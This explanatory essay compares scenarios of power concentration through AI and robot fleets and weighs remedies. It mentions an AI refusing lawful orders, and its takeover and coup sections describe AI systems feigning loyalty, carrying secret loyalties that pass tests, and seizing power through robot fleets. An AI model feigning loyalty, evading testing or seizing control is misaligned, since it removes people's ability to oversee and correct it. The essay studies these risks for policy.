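| | Corporate control | AI takeover | AI-enabled coup | Gradual disempowerment | Company–state war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who ends up in charge | A few owners | Misaligned AI systems | One person or a small group | Perhaps nobody | Whoever survives |
| Are laws broken? | Not necessarily | Yes, in effect | Yes, at least at the end | Not necessarily | Yes |
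| Speed | Years to decades | Disputed | Quick, after a long preparation | Probably decades | Years of tension, then months |
| Warning signs | Visible, but look like ordinary business | Possibly hidden | Partly hidden | Visible, but may look like prosperity | Visible |
| Would aligned AI prevent it? | Not if it obeys the owners | Yes | Depends whom it obeys | Not by itself | Depends whom it obeys |
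| Reversible? | At first | Probably not | Perhaps at first | Less and less | Deaths are not |
| Worst outcome | Lasting rule over people the owners don't need | Extinction | Permanent dictatorship | Extinction | Death of most humans |

The "Not necessarily" entry under corporate control means that the scenario could develop without a crime. A company can legally rent out robots, buy its suppliers, lobby for exemptions and give its founder most of the votes. In practice, the company would probably break some laws, because robots would injure people and competition law forbids some ways of excluding rivals. But a prosecutor might not be able to identify a moment when the owners seized power.

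The line between legal and illegal is also blurry for coups. In another Forethought example, a popular president fills the government with AI systems that put presidential orders first, and the courts permit it, so most of what makes the coup possible happens legally. An AI takeover would involve acts such as hacking that would be crimes if a person did them, although software cannot commit a crime.

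People disagree about how fast an AI takeover would happen mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. If AI systems improve their successors within weeks, a system could become far more capable than its overseers almost before they noticed. If progress is slower, several takeover attempts could fail before one succeeds. The speed of corporate control is uncertain for the same reason. Factories, permits and long contracts would normally delay it for years, but an owner with much better AI than anyone else might design and build robots much faster.

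Some warning signs of corporate control are public, since anyone can read a listed company's accounts and a city's contracts. But a rising market share is also a sign of ordinary business success, so officials could see the evidence build for years without treating it as a warning. A misaligned or secretly loyal AI system might give no sign at all, though a failed takeover or coup attempt by a weaker system would be hard to mistake for normal business activity.

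The largest disagreement is about whether aligned AI would help. If "aligned" means that a system does what its owner wants, alignment prevents an AI takeover but makes corporate control easier, because owners can trust their robots with more tasks. If it also means that the system respects the law and other people's interests, alignment could prevent much of the harm, since a robot might refuse to drag a judge out of a courtroom. But the owners who would have to pay to train robots this way may not want robots that refuse orders.

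Even good alignment might not stop gradual disempowerment. Suppose every manager has an honest AI adviser that correctly reports that replacing the remaining staff would save money. The managers then replace the staff, even though no AI system has misbehaved. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

Sienicki and Sienicki count human disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost every realistic way of restoring their influence, so handing a task to machines is not enough. By that test, a city that rents robot guards can still recover as long as it can cancel the contract and find replacements. Corporate control becomes irreversible only once the government cannot enforce a decision without the company's help. Similarly, soldiers or civil servants could undo a coup in its first week, but a leader who has replaced them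 with loyal machines might stay in power indefinitely.

The worst outcome of corporate control is also debatable. The owners are human and presumably want to live, so the scenario cannot lead to extinction unless it turns into something else, such as a war or an AI takeover. But the owners could abandon or kill people who had become an inconvenience. It is also unclear whether corporate control would count as permanent disempowerment, which Sienicki and Sienicki define as a loss of influence by "humanity". If twelve owners kept all the influence, humanity would not strictly have lost it, even though the other eight billion people would have none.

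### Human control by which human?

On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its own AI models. The 37-page code aims to keep people in meaningful control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026).

*Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) describes the rules for keeping control of AI models in Microsoft's draft code. A model must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown, and must not hide its actions from human auditors. A model working by itself has an agreed stopping point and needs new permission to go past it. Text that it finds on a website or receives from another AI system has no authority over it by default. If it can only finish a task by seriously violating the code, it must fail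 the task. Microsoft was not yet training models on the draft, and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

These are sensible protections against a takeover, but they leave open which humans have control. The code ranks first, then the policies of the "operator", the business that builds a product on the model, and then the preferences of the user. The code covers only Microsoft's own MAI models, not other companies' models that Microsoft hosts. Suppose a supplier used an MAI model in robots that guard a housing estate, and the residents told the robot at the gate to admit a delivery driver. If the supplier had a policy of excluding drivers from a company it was quarrelling with, the robot would keep him out. It would still be under human control, but the supplier's rather than the residents'.

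That ranking does not include the driver, although the code's rules, which Microsoft also writes, might protect him. Microsoft gave the public six weeks to comment, which is more than many companies do, but it decides what to change. Hennis notes that the ranking does not alter anyone's duties under the law or a contract. The residents could therefore sue the supplier, but the robot would keep excluding the driver during the lawsuit.

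The rule on shutdown has the same limitation. A robot that never resists shutdown is safer if it malfunctions, but the supplier may be the only one who can switch it off.

Preventing takeovers is in tension with preventing coups, because developers want machines that give way to people but also refuse some orders from the people in charge. One possible compromise is a robot that may decline to act but never resists being stopped, and Microsoft's draft goes some way toward this. Under this compromise, an owner could not use the robots to attack a crowd if the code forbade it and the owner could not change the code, but the owner could still withdraw them.

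### Which danger comes first?

Carvalho thinks fears of malicious superintelligence and killer robots have overshadowed the political and economic risks of AI. An episode of the animated series *Love, Death & Robots* illustrates this with a superintelligent yogurt that proves more competent than America's politicians and takes executive power. According to Policy Circle's *AI oligarchy could break democracy's old bargain*, Carvalho sees the yogurt as the elite that AI creates, and the machine as only that elite's tool.

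In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders also call the concentration of wealth and power that AI companies seek the greatest risk to society. They worry that local quarrels about land and electricity distract people from it. The essay, also published as *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* (2026), describes the safety positions that leading AI companies support as "more marketing than principled concern". Schneier and Sanders want campaigners to resist corporate power instead of debating superintelligence.

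A company that warns of terrible dangers may also hope for rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. But a company can profit from a true warning, so its motives are weak evidence of how large the danger is.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, has long put more weight on the risk of an AI takeover than on corporate control. People who share this view can argue that a society might recover from greedy owners, as it has before, but could not recover from machines that had outwitted everyone. A takeover would also hurt the owners, because they would lose control of their own robots.

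Davidson ranks AI-enabled coups beside AI takeover in importance. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, also takes both dangers seriously. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described advanced AI as "a country of geniuses in a data center", and the essay asks whether the company or the AI would rule that country. AI systems need ever more data, electricity and computers, so only a few organisations may be able to afford the best ones. The essay raises the concern that power will end up concentrated by default, in those organisations or in the AI itself.

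Most of this disagreement is about whether the companies will be able to control what they build, and whether courts and elections could still restrain the owners once they have the machines. If the companies can keep control, Carvalho's fears look more urgent than Christiano's. Someone who answers yes to both questions has much less to fear from any of these scenarios.

### What the probability estimates cover

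Several researchers have estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe, including Toby Ord in *The Precipice* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), and Christiano in *My Views on "Doom"* (2023). Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). An existential catastrophe here means extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's future.

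| Who | Date of estimate | What the number covers | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century | About 10% |
| Carlsmith | 2021, revised in 2022 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | About 5%, then more than 10% |
| Christiano | April 2023 | AI takeover, including by later systems that AI builds | 22% |
| Grace and colleagues | Late 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment from AI | 5% (median answer) |

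These are personal judgements, and all of them predate today's AI. Christiano warned that his numbers were unstable, and he would probably give higher ones now. The definitions also differ. Ord's estimate leaves out a dictator with perfectly obedient machines, while the survey question could include one, depending on how the respondent understood "disempowerment".

Forethought calls the risk of AI-enabled coups significant but does not attach a number to it. Nobody seems to have published a probability for the corporate scenario. Christiano's 2023 list comes closest. He put the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46 per cent. Of that, 22 points were for takeover and 9 for deaths on a huge scale from other causes, such as war. The other 15 covered everything else, including "a permanent dystopia". Lasting corporate rule would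 fall mostly within those 15 points, along with many other outcomes, so 15 per cent is roughly an upper limit on the probability he would have given it.

In the survey by Grace and colleagues, about 71 per cent of the researchers thought that AI's potential to worsen inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern. Many of them therefore take the economic half of the scenario seriously, but the figure doesn't measure their concern about robots that use force.

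One reason there is no estimate of the chance of corporate control is that, unlike a coup, it has no obvious starting date. A forecaster would first have to decide how many robots the owners need, and how many court orders they must be able to ignore, to count as being in control.

### Would human rule be worse than AI rule?

In a set of rough notes, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Davidson questioned whether a human ruler would be preferable to an AI, even though a human at least knows what pain is. Developers train AI models to be honest, patient and helpful, and the models often behave better than people do. Someone who seizes a country is also likely to be more ruthless than the average person, because ruthless people are more likely to try and more likely to succeed.

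But a takeover would be evidence that the training had failed. A model that served customers politely for two years and then seized power stations probably didn't have the goals it appeared to have. Its goals might also be unrelated to anything people value. In another of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, for example, machines cover farmland with solar panels because electricity is more profitable than food, and most people starve, although no machine set out to kill them. In Christiano's 2023 estimates, most humans die in about half of AI takeovers.

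Human rulers would probably keep more people alive than an AI that seized power, because they have families and friends, and most of them enjoy being admired. But people can be cruel for pleasure or revenge, while an indifferent machine would have no reason to torture anyone. Human tyrants have often ruled until they died, and Forethought warns that a coup leader could use AI systems to keep pursuing the same goals long after death.

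Corporate owners would probably be milder than a dictator, at least at first. There are several of them, they have customers to keep, and they may still need the courts to enforce their contracts. These advantages could fade if the owners merged their companies or stopped needing customers. Severity is also only one factor in deciding which risk to work on, because a slightly less terrible outcome deserves more attention if it is much more likely or much easier to prevent.

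### How one scenario could lead to another

An AI system trying to take over would have to keep power stations running, repair its computers and stop people from unplugging them. Today, only people can do most of that work. A large private fleet of capable robots would give the AI a way to do it. The company would already have tested the robots, connected them to one control system and placed them inside important buildings. A hacker or a coup leader could want the fleet for the same reason.

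Dividing the country's robots among more suppliers would lead to more accidents but a much smaller chance of a national disaster. Suppose each supplier has a 1 per cent chance each year of losing control of its whole fleet. With a single supplier, that is also the chance of losing control of every robot in the country. With ten equal suppliers whose failures are independent, the chance that at least one loses control is nearly 10 per cent, but it would usually lose only a tenth of the robots, and the other fleets could help to stop them. The protection from having several suppliers mostly disappears if they all run their robots on the same flawed AI model.

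A coup could also turn into an AI takeover. A leader might seize power with AI systems that only pretend to be loyal. The coup would appear to succeed until the systems no longer needed the leader and took control themselves. By then, the people who could have resisted might be in prison or out of work.

Fear of an AI takeover can also lead governments to concentrate power in a few companies. If advanced AI is as dangerous as a biological weapon, it seems reckless to let thousands of firms build it or anyone download it. A government might therefore license three companies with good security and ban the rest. It would have fewer laboratories to inspect and might well prevent a disaster. But it would also give those companies the protection from competition that a sole robot licensor needs to charge high prices. Forethought advises against centralising AI development unless that is necessary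 to reduce other risks.

Companies sometimes keep their power after losing control of their AI. On 29 September 2026, days after OpenAI confirmed the intrusions into government websites, executives of the largest AI companies and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to Görgen, the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties.

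A government that feared corporate control above all might spread the best AI as widely as possible. More people could then compete with the robot companies, but more could also misuse AI or lose control of it. If this led to a serious accident, the public might demand that the government hand AI back to a few trusted firms.

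## What could keep the owners answerable?

Lawmakers, customers and researchers have proposed many ways to restrain the owners of robot fleets, but most would address only one part of the scenario. Neither a law against armed robots nor a tax on monopoly profits, for example, would both prevent injuries and keep prices down. Some remedies would also last only as long as the owners tolerated them.

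### Promises and bans on armed robots

In October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Unitree and four other robot makers pledged in an open letter that "we will not weaponize our advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" (quoted in Michigan Tech, *Leading robotics firms say general purpose robots should not be weaponized*, 2022). They also promised not to help anyone else do so. A maker can enforce this through its terms of sale, by refusing to supply or repair robots for a customer who mounts a gun on one. A maker of inspection robots loses very little business by making this promise, and may even gain some from customers who dislike videos of robot dogs with rifles.

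ZME Science's *Major tech companies pledge against robot weaponization* notes that the signatories accepted existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement. They also hadn't settled how to stop customers from arming robots. A signatory that abandoned the pledge would mostly face bad publicity. Other makers made no such promise. Within two months of the pledge, a Chinese company had shown a drone setting down a robot dog with a machine gun on its back. Ghost Robotics, an American company, sells to the US and allied governments, and its chief executive at the time said it would not dictate how they used its machines.

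Robot makers have also asked for laws, which would bind their competitors too. The bill that has advanced furthest is the Massachusetts House of Representatives' *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026). The bill would make it a crime to knowingly make, sell, possess or operate a robot that carries a weapon, including pepper spray and rubber bullets. A first offence would carry at least 18 months in prison. Using a robot to physically restrain someone would be a separate crime. The bill does not exempt private guards, though it exempts the armed forces, defence contractors working within their contracts, and police who need to destroy a bomb, or to destroy property when lives are in danger.

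Under this bill, the operator who pressed "hold" on Joan Petrie, the shopper in the earlier example, might have committed a crime. The maximum fine for a first offence is $1,000, which a large guard company would hardly notice. But Petrie could also sue for damages and a court order against the practice, and recover reasonable legal fees and costs if she won, which could make it worthwhile for a lawyer to take her case. If the robot had blocked her without an operator, she would have to show that somebody "knowingly" used it to restrain her, which would be harder.

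The main objection to banning armed robots is that police sometimes need them. California's legislature passed a ban in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because police use robots to drive armed, barricaded suspects into the open, according to Putman's *Calif. governor vetoes bill that would prohibit weaponized drones*. The legislature's follow-up, *Senate Bill No. 93* (2025), failed in February 2026. A New York bill avoids the objection by exempting the police and the military, according to Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*. The digital rights group EFF argues instead that a ban must cover police robots and include Tasers and pepper spray as well as lethal weapons.

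There is little evidence yet of how such bans work. Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026) reports that the Massachusetts House passed its bill 155 to 1 in May 2026. At the end of August, a month after the formal session closed, LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026) still listed the bill with a Senate committee.

The bill's supporters seem to have had lone attackers in mind. Athol Daily News' *House approves weaponized drone bill to address real threats* (2026) reports that they cited a Tennessee man who was preparing to bomb an electricity substation with a drone, and an Arizona teenager who had planned to attack a Pride parade. A company could obey the law and still command 100,000 unarmed robots weighing 400 pounds each. But it would have to arm them to do the most harm, and prosecutors might notice that.

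### Licensing robots like guards

A guard licence for robots would cover unarmed ones too. A state could approve each model and major software update, require remote operators to qualify as guards, and limit how many robots one person supervises. It could also require the supplier to hold a licence.

California already licenses driverless cars in roughly this way. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian after another car had thrown her into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, without waiting for her to win a lawsuit, the state stopped Cruise's whole driverless fleet by suspending its permits. It said that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. General Motors, which owned Cruise, gave up on the robotaxi business the following year.

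Licensing delays useful updates and favours large companies. If testing an update costs $5 million, a supplier with 200,000 guard posts pays $25 per post, while one with 10,000 pays $500. A more serious problem is that a city might not dare to suspend a supplier's licence if its courts and jails all use that supplier's robots, whereas San Francisco could manage without Cruise's cars the morning after their suspension.

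A company could also develop weapons of its own. Forethought argues that private AI companies should not research weapons that could enable a coup unless both legislators and the executive oversee the work. Inspectors should judge a factory by what it could produce. A plant that makes delivery drones needs oversight if its owner could quickly and quietly convert it to making weapons.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent for inspecting robot companies. Under it, international inspectors visit ordinary commercial chemical plants because some of these plants could make weapons. Inspecting robots would be harder, since an overnight software update can change what a robot does. Inspections would also show the government exactly what the company could build, and the government might want it for itself.

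### Who can give the orders?

Forethought recommends that armies buy autonomous weapons from several suppliers, so that no single supplier could stage a coup by subverting its own machines. The suppliers should also use different AI developers, because one developer could put the same secret loyalty into every brand. A city could apply this rule to guard robots through its purchasing contracts, though it would need more training and get smaller discounts. The disputes over Starlink, Microsoft and Anthropic suggest that the rule would help, since the users who could switch suppliers kept most of their freedom. The rule would no longer work if one supplier bought the others.

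Another approach is to divide command. Forethought suggests either assigning small groups of weapons to different officers, so that a general still has to persuade subordinates, or requiring several people to approve orders to a large group of weapons, perhaps with a court able to veto them. For a private fleet, the approvers might come from the supplier, the customer and a public authority.

Suppose five people hold keys, and each has a 20 per cent chance of refusing an outrageous order, like the human guards in the earlier example. If three approvals are enough, they block the order only about 6 per cent of the time. If it takes four, they block it 26 per cent of the time, and if it takes all five, 67 per cent. Unanimity is too slow for a robot that has to pull someone out of a fire, but it might suit the use of force against a crowd. It also matters who appoints the keyholders, because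 an owner who can dismiss them can replace anyone who refuses and try again.

Customers would be safest if they could run their robots without the supplier. A law could require suppliers to deposit their software, keys and repair manuals with a third party, which would release them to a customer if the supplier cut off service. Experience with cars suggests that manufacturers would fight such a law. In 2020 Massachusetts voters approved a law giving owners and independent garages access to data that cars transmit. Carmakers sued within weeks, arguing partly that open access would help hackers, and the state did not begin enforcing the law until 2023. Robots pose a further difficulty, because a landlord who no longer needs the supplier can also ignore its objections to how he treats his tenants.

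The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). This would help against AI that stops obeying people, but if applied to guard robots, it would require suppliers to keep the power to shut them down remotely. Forethought wants autonomous weapons to have a hard-coded off-switch that does not depend on the AI model to work. A public authority with such a switch could stop a fleet that the owner refused to stop.

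Limiting founders' votes would reduce their power inside the company. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, wants founders' extra votes to expire within seven years. A government could also review who buys large stakes in robot companies, as it does with banks. In the United States, anyone who wants a quarter of a bank's voting shares must first notify a regulator, which can block the purchase. However, some founders would keep their companies private, and others would look for friendlier laws. In 2024, after a Delaware judge cancelled Musk's Tesla pay award, SpaceX and then Tesla moved their legal homes to Texas. A national rule would be harder to avoid by moving to another state.

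### Robots that refuse unlawful orders

If robots replace guards who might refuse an order, developers could try to train the robots to refuse too. Developers already write documents called model specs, which describe how an AI system should behave, and train the system to follow them. Forethought wants these specs to require AI to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. Inside a company, AI should not help executives escape oversight by the board or shareholders. It should also alert independent people outside the company when someone asks for help with a coup.

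Something like this exists for chatbots. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, which says Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. But the constitution covers only Anthropic's general-access models, so the company can train specialised ones by other rules. A security robot would also have to judge what is happening in a crowd, which is much harder than declining to write a plan.

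Suppose a mayor orders robots to clear a square because a protest's permit has expired, and a lawyer shows the robots a court order extending it. The mayor says the order is a forgery. A robot could follow the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, but Forethought warns that this would give the writers too much power, since they may have intentions that nobody else can see in the text. It could predict what an appointed committee would decide, but a committee that every robot obeyed could seize power itself. Or the robot could interpret the text on its own, but then somebody might find a loophole that permits an attack. Forethought does not choose among these options, but recommends testing the rules in advance against a huge number of strange cases.

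Legislators should probably decide when a robot may touch or detain someone, because that is a question about people's rights. The supplier could turn their decision into a specification for a regulator to approve. Independent testers would then try to make the robots break the rules. They would need access to the training data and code, since a robot with a secret loyalty might behave perfectly in a test. They could also record a digital fingerprint of the approved software and use it to check that robots on the street are still running that version.

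Robots that can refuse unlawful orders will also refuse some lawful ones, even if they rarely make mistakes. Suppose a fleet receives a million orders a year, ten of them unlawful, and the robots misjudge 1 per cent of orders of either kind. They will probably refuse all ten unlawful orders, along with about 10,000 lawful ones. Customers would soon demand an override button, and anyone with access to it could make the robots obey the unlawful orders too.

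An owner who can retrain the robots can also train them to stop refusing orders. Forethought says that any further training could produce a model that breaks its original rules, and that senior executives are the greatest threat because they can demand access. Refusals would be a much stronger safeguard if the robots' hardware accepted only software that the regulator had approved.

### Competition, taxes and public shares

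Competition policy is Carvalho's main answer to concentrated profit. Regulators usually ask whether a merger would raise prices or slow innovation. Carvalho also wants them to ask whether it would give someone enough power to threaten democracy. Preventing such power was one purpose of the first American competition law, the Sherman Act of 1890. Its author, Senator John Sherman, warned against submitting to "an autocrat of trade".

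Regulators often measure market concentration by adding up the squares of the companies' market shares. A market split equally among three robot suppliers scores about 3,333, on a scale where a monopoly scores 10,000. The score stays the same even if one person controls all three suppliers, so Carvalho suggests also measuring how much of the economy each person or organisation controls.

An investor can control far more company value than their share of the profits would suggest. In Carvalho's example, an investor buys 51 per cent of a company worth $100 billion. That company buys 51 per cent of ten companies worth $10 billion each, and each of those buys 51 per cent of ten companies worth $1 billion. The investor now controls companies worth $300 billion but is entitled to only about 30 per cent of their profits.

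In 1911, more than four years after the government filed its case, the US Supreme Court upheld an order that broke Standard Oil into 34 parts. Shareholders received a piece of each, so John D. Rockefeller remained the largest owner across the supposedly separate companies and grew richer as their share prices rose. Carvalho expects AI companies to resist with lobbying and lawyers, and thinks the public may have to depend on a rival or sympathetic group within the elite. Competition policy could also do harm if it punished companies merely for succeeding or stopped them from investing.

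Taxes would take some of the monopoly's profit but leave the monopoly in place. In principle, a tax on economic rent doesn't discourage useful work, because the owner would have carried on for less. Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78 per cent, and they still drill there. Rent from robots would be harder to tax, since a company can move software profits abroad more easily than profits from an oil field.

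Carvalho's remedies don't include profit sharing, but they do address a related problem. As automation shrinks income tax revenue, countries without advanced AI would have trouble taxing companies based in the United States. Carvalho therefore wants other democracies to develop "sovereign AI" that they own and control at home. So far this only partly reduces their dependence on American companies, since one of the examples, Denmark's Gefion supercomputer, runs on Nvidia chips.

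A public fund could also buy shares and pay the dividends to citizens. To see what that would change, suppose the sole licensor, which earns $175,200 a year above cost on each guard post, has 200,000 posts. It makes about $35 billion a year and pays it all to shareholders. The founder owns a tenth of the shares, but each of the founder's shares carries ten votes.

| Arrangement | Public receives per year | Founder receives per year | Founder's votes |
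|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | Nothing | $3.5 billion | 53% |
| 50 per cent tax on the profit | $17.5 billion | $1.8 billion | 53% |
| Public fund owns all other shares | $31.5 billion | $3.5 billion | 53% |
| The same, with one vote per share | $31.5 billion | $3.5 billion | 10% |

In the third row, the public receives nine-tenths of the profit, about $93 a year for each American, but the founder still decides whom the robots stop. Only the change in voting rights changes who commands the robots, and it gives command to whoever runs the fund.

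The American government has recently taken a share of the profits in one company and some control over another. In August 2025 it took about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel but agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters. Two months earlier it received a "golden share" in US Steel, which pays no dividend but allows the president to block certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters. A golden share in a robot company could let a public authority veto changes to its refusal rules, and would cost taxpayers almost nothing.

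### Would current proposals cover robot fleets?

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three serious proposals for regulating advanced AI, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes their common structure, in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of AI models and the government could block dangerous ones. These rules might indirectly cover a robot fleet that ran on one of the most advanced models, but probably not a fleet that ran on a smaller model.

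The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, is the strictest proposal. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before use, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. That wording fits a robot that malfunctions much better than one that throws out a tenant on its owner's orders.

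Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act is looser and sets no binding federal safety standards. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the bill's July version focuses on the largest developers and most advanced models. As described, none of these proposals limits how many robots a company may own or who may control them.

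The SAFE AI Act would leave states room to pass their own laws. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs as calling the act "a floor – not a ceiling", so Massachusetts could still pass its ban on armed robots.

European Union law covers more robots, because much of it applies to products regardless of how advanced their AI is. Besides the liability and AI rules that would help Petrie, a new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, sets safety requirements for autonomous mobile machines. But it excludes weapons, and the AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU's general law on services doesn't cover private security, so each country licenses guards under its own rules.

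European competition law allows a company to hold a dominant position but forbids it to abuse one. The Digital Markets Act puts extra duties on the largest online platforms, such as search engines and app stores, but the services it lists do not include robot fleets. A company could own a million safe, unarmed patrol robots, with good records and a fair complaints process, and comply with all of these laws.

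### The company or the state?

A government that cannot restrain a private fleet might take it over. This would give the public some control, since voters can remove a government but most people have no way to remove a company's founder. But a president with obedient robots has less to fear from voters, because the robots will not refuse an order to close the polling stations. Even a small public stake can give power to one person. The terms of the US Steel golden share name Donald Trump personally as the one who exercises it while he is president.

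Spreading robots among many owners avoids a single ruler but gives more people the means to hurt others. Massachusetts legislators worried about attackers who would need only one drone each. A landlord with ten armed robots could terrify his tenants, even though he couldn't overthrow a government.

For dangerous AI capabilities, Forethought prefers a middle course in which several trusted bodies have access or oversight. For robots, this might mean small, unarmed private fleets from many suppliers, and a stronger public force split between national and local authorities. Legislators and courts would need to see the orders the public force receives. Such a force would cost more and respond more slowly in an emergency, and conflicts might arise between its parts.

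Forethought also raises, more tentatively, the possibility of banning fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. Only human soldiers could then respond to an uprising, the situation in which soldiers' refusal to obey orders has mattered most. The ban would preserve the chance of refusal as long as the country still had enough human soldiers.

Officials also need oversight, and Carvalho suggests choosing a fraction of legislators and minor officials at random from the population, as jurors are. A robot company can cultivate an elected committee chairman for years, but it can't know whom a lottery will pick. Carvalho acknowledges that the people picked would have less expertise and no voters to answer to. Ireland has used a more limited version, in which an assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens recommended changing the country's abortion law before the 2018 referendum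 and voters made the final decision. A similar panel could review proposed changes to robots' refusal rules.

### If the owner fights back

The table ranks the remedies by how hard they would be for an owner to defeat, starting with the hardest. It leaves out taxes and public dividends because an owner could pay them in full and still command every robot.

| Remedy | How an owner might defeat it |
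|---|---|
| Public force that doesn't use the owner's robots | Persuade the government, over years, to replace it |
| Several independent suppliers | Buy them, or supply the AI they all use |
| Customers who can run robots alone | Withhold updates and parts until the robots wear out |
| Guard licences and factory inspections | Threaten to withdraw service, or win over the regulator |
| Bans on armed robots | Obtain an exemption, or arm the robots secretly |
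| Command divided among several people | Replace those who refuse |
| Limits on the founder's votes | Move the company, or control it through other companies |
| Refusal training | Retrain the robots |
| Voluntary pledges | Withdraw them |

The first three remedies rank highest because they give other people working machines or staff before any dispute begins. Licences and bans rank lower because officials have to enforce them against a company they may depend on. This order is a judgement and could change with the details. Refusal training would move up several places if a regulator controlled which software the robots could run, and divided command would move up if the owner could not choose the keyholders.

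Forethought thinks safeguards could substantially reduce the risk of a coup, though it concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of them on the way to seizing power. This is partly because a leader may never consider a coup without a clear opportunity. The same could be true of a company's founder, so even a weak safeguard may help if it is in place early. Carvalho also wants governments to act before the winners know who they are and start defending their position.

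Now is probably the time for cities to negotiate these protections in contracts for robot guards. A supplier that is losing money and short of orders can hardly refuse a city that asks for a second supplier, or for robots that keep working when the contract ends.
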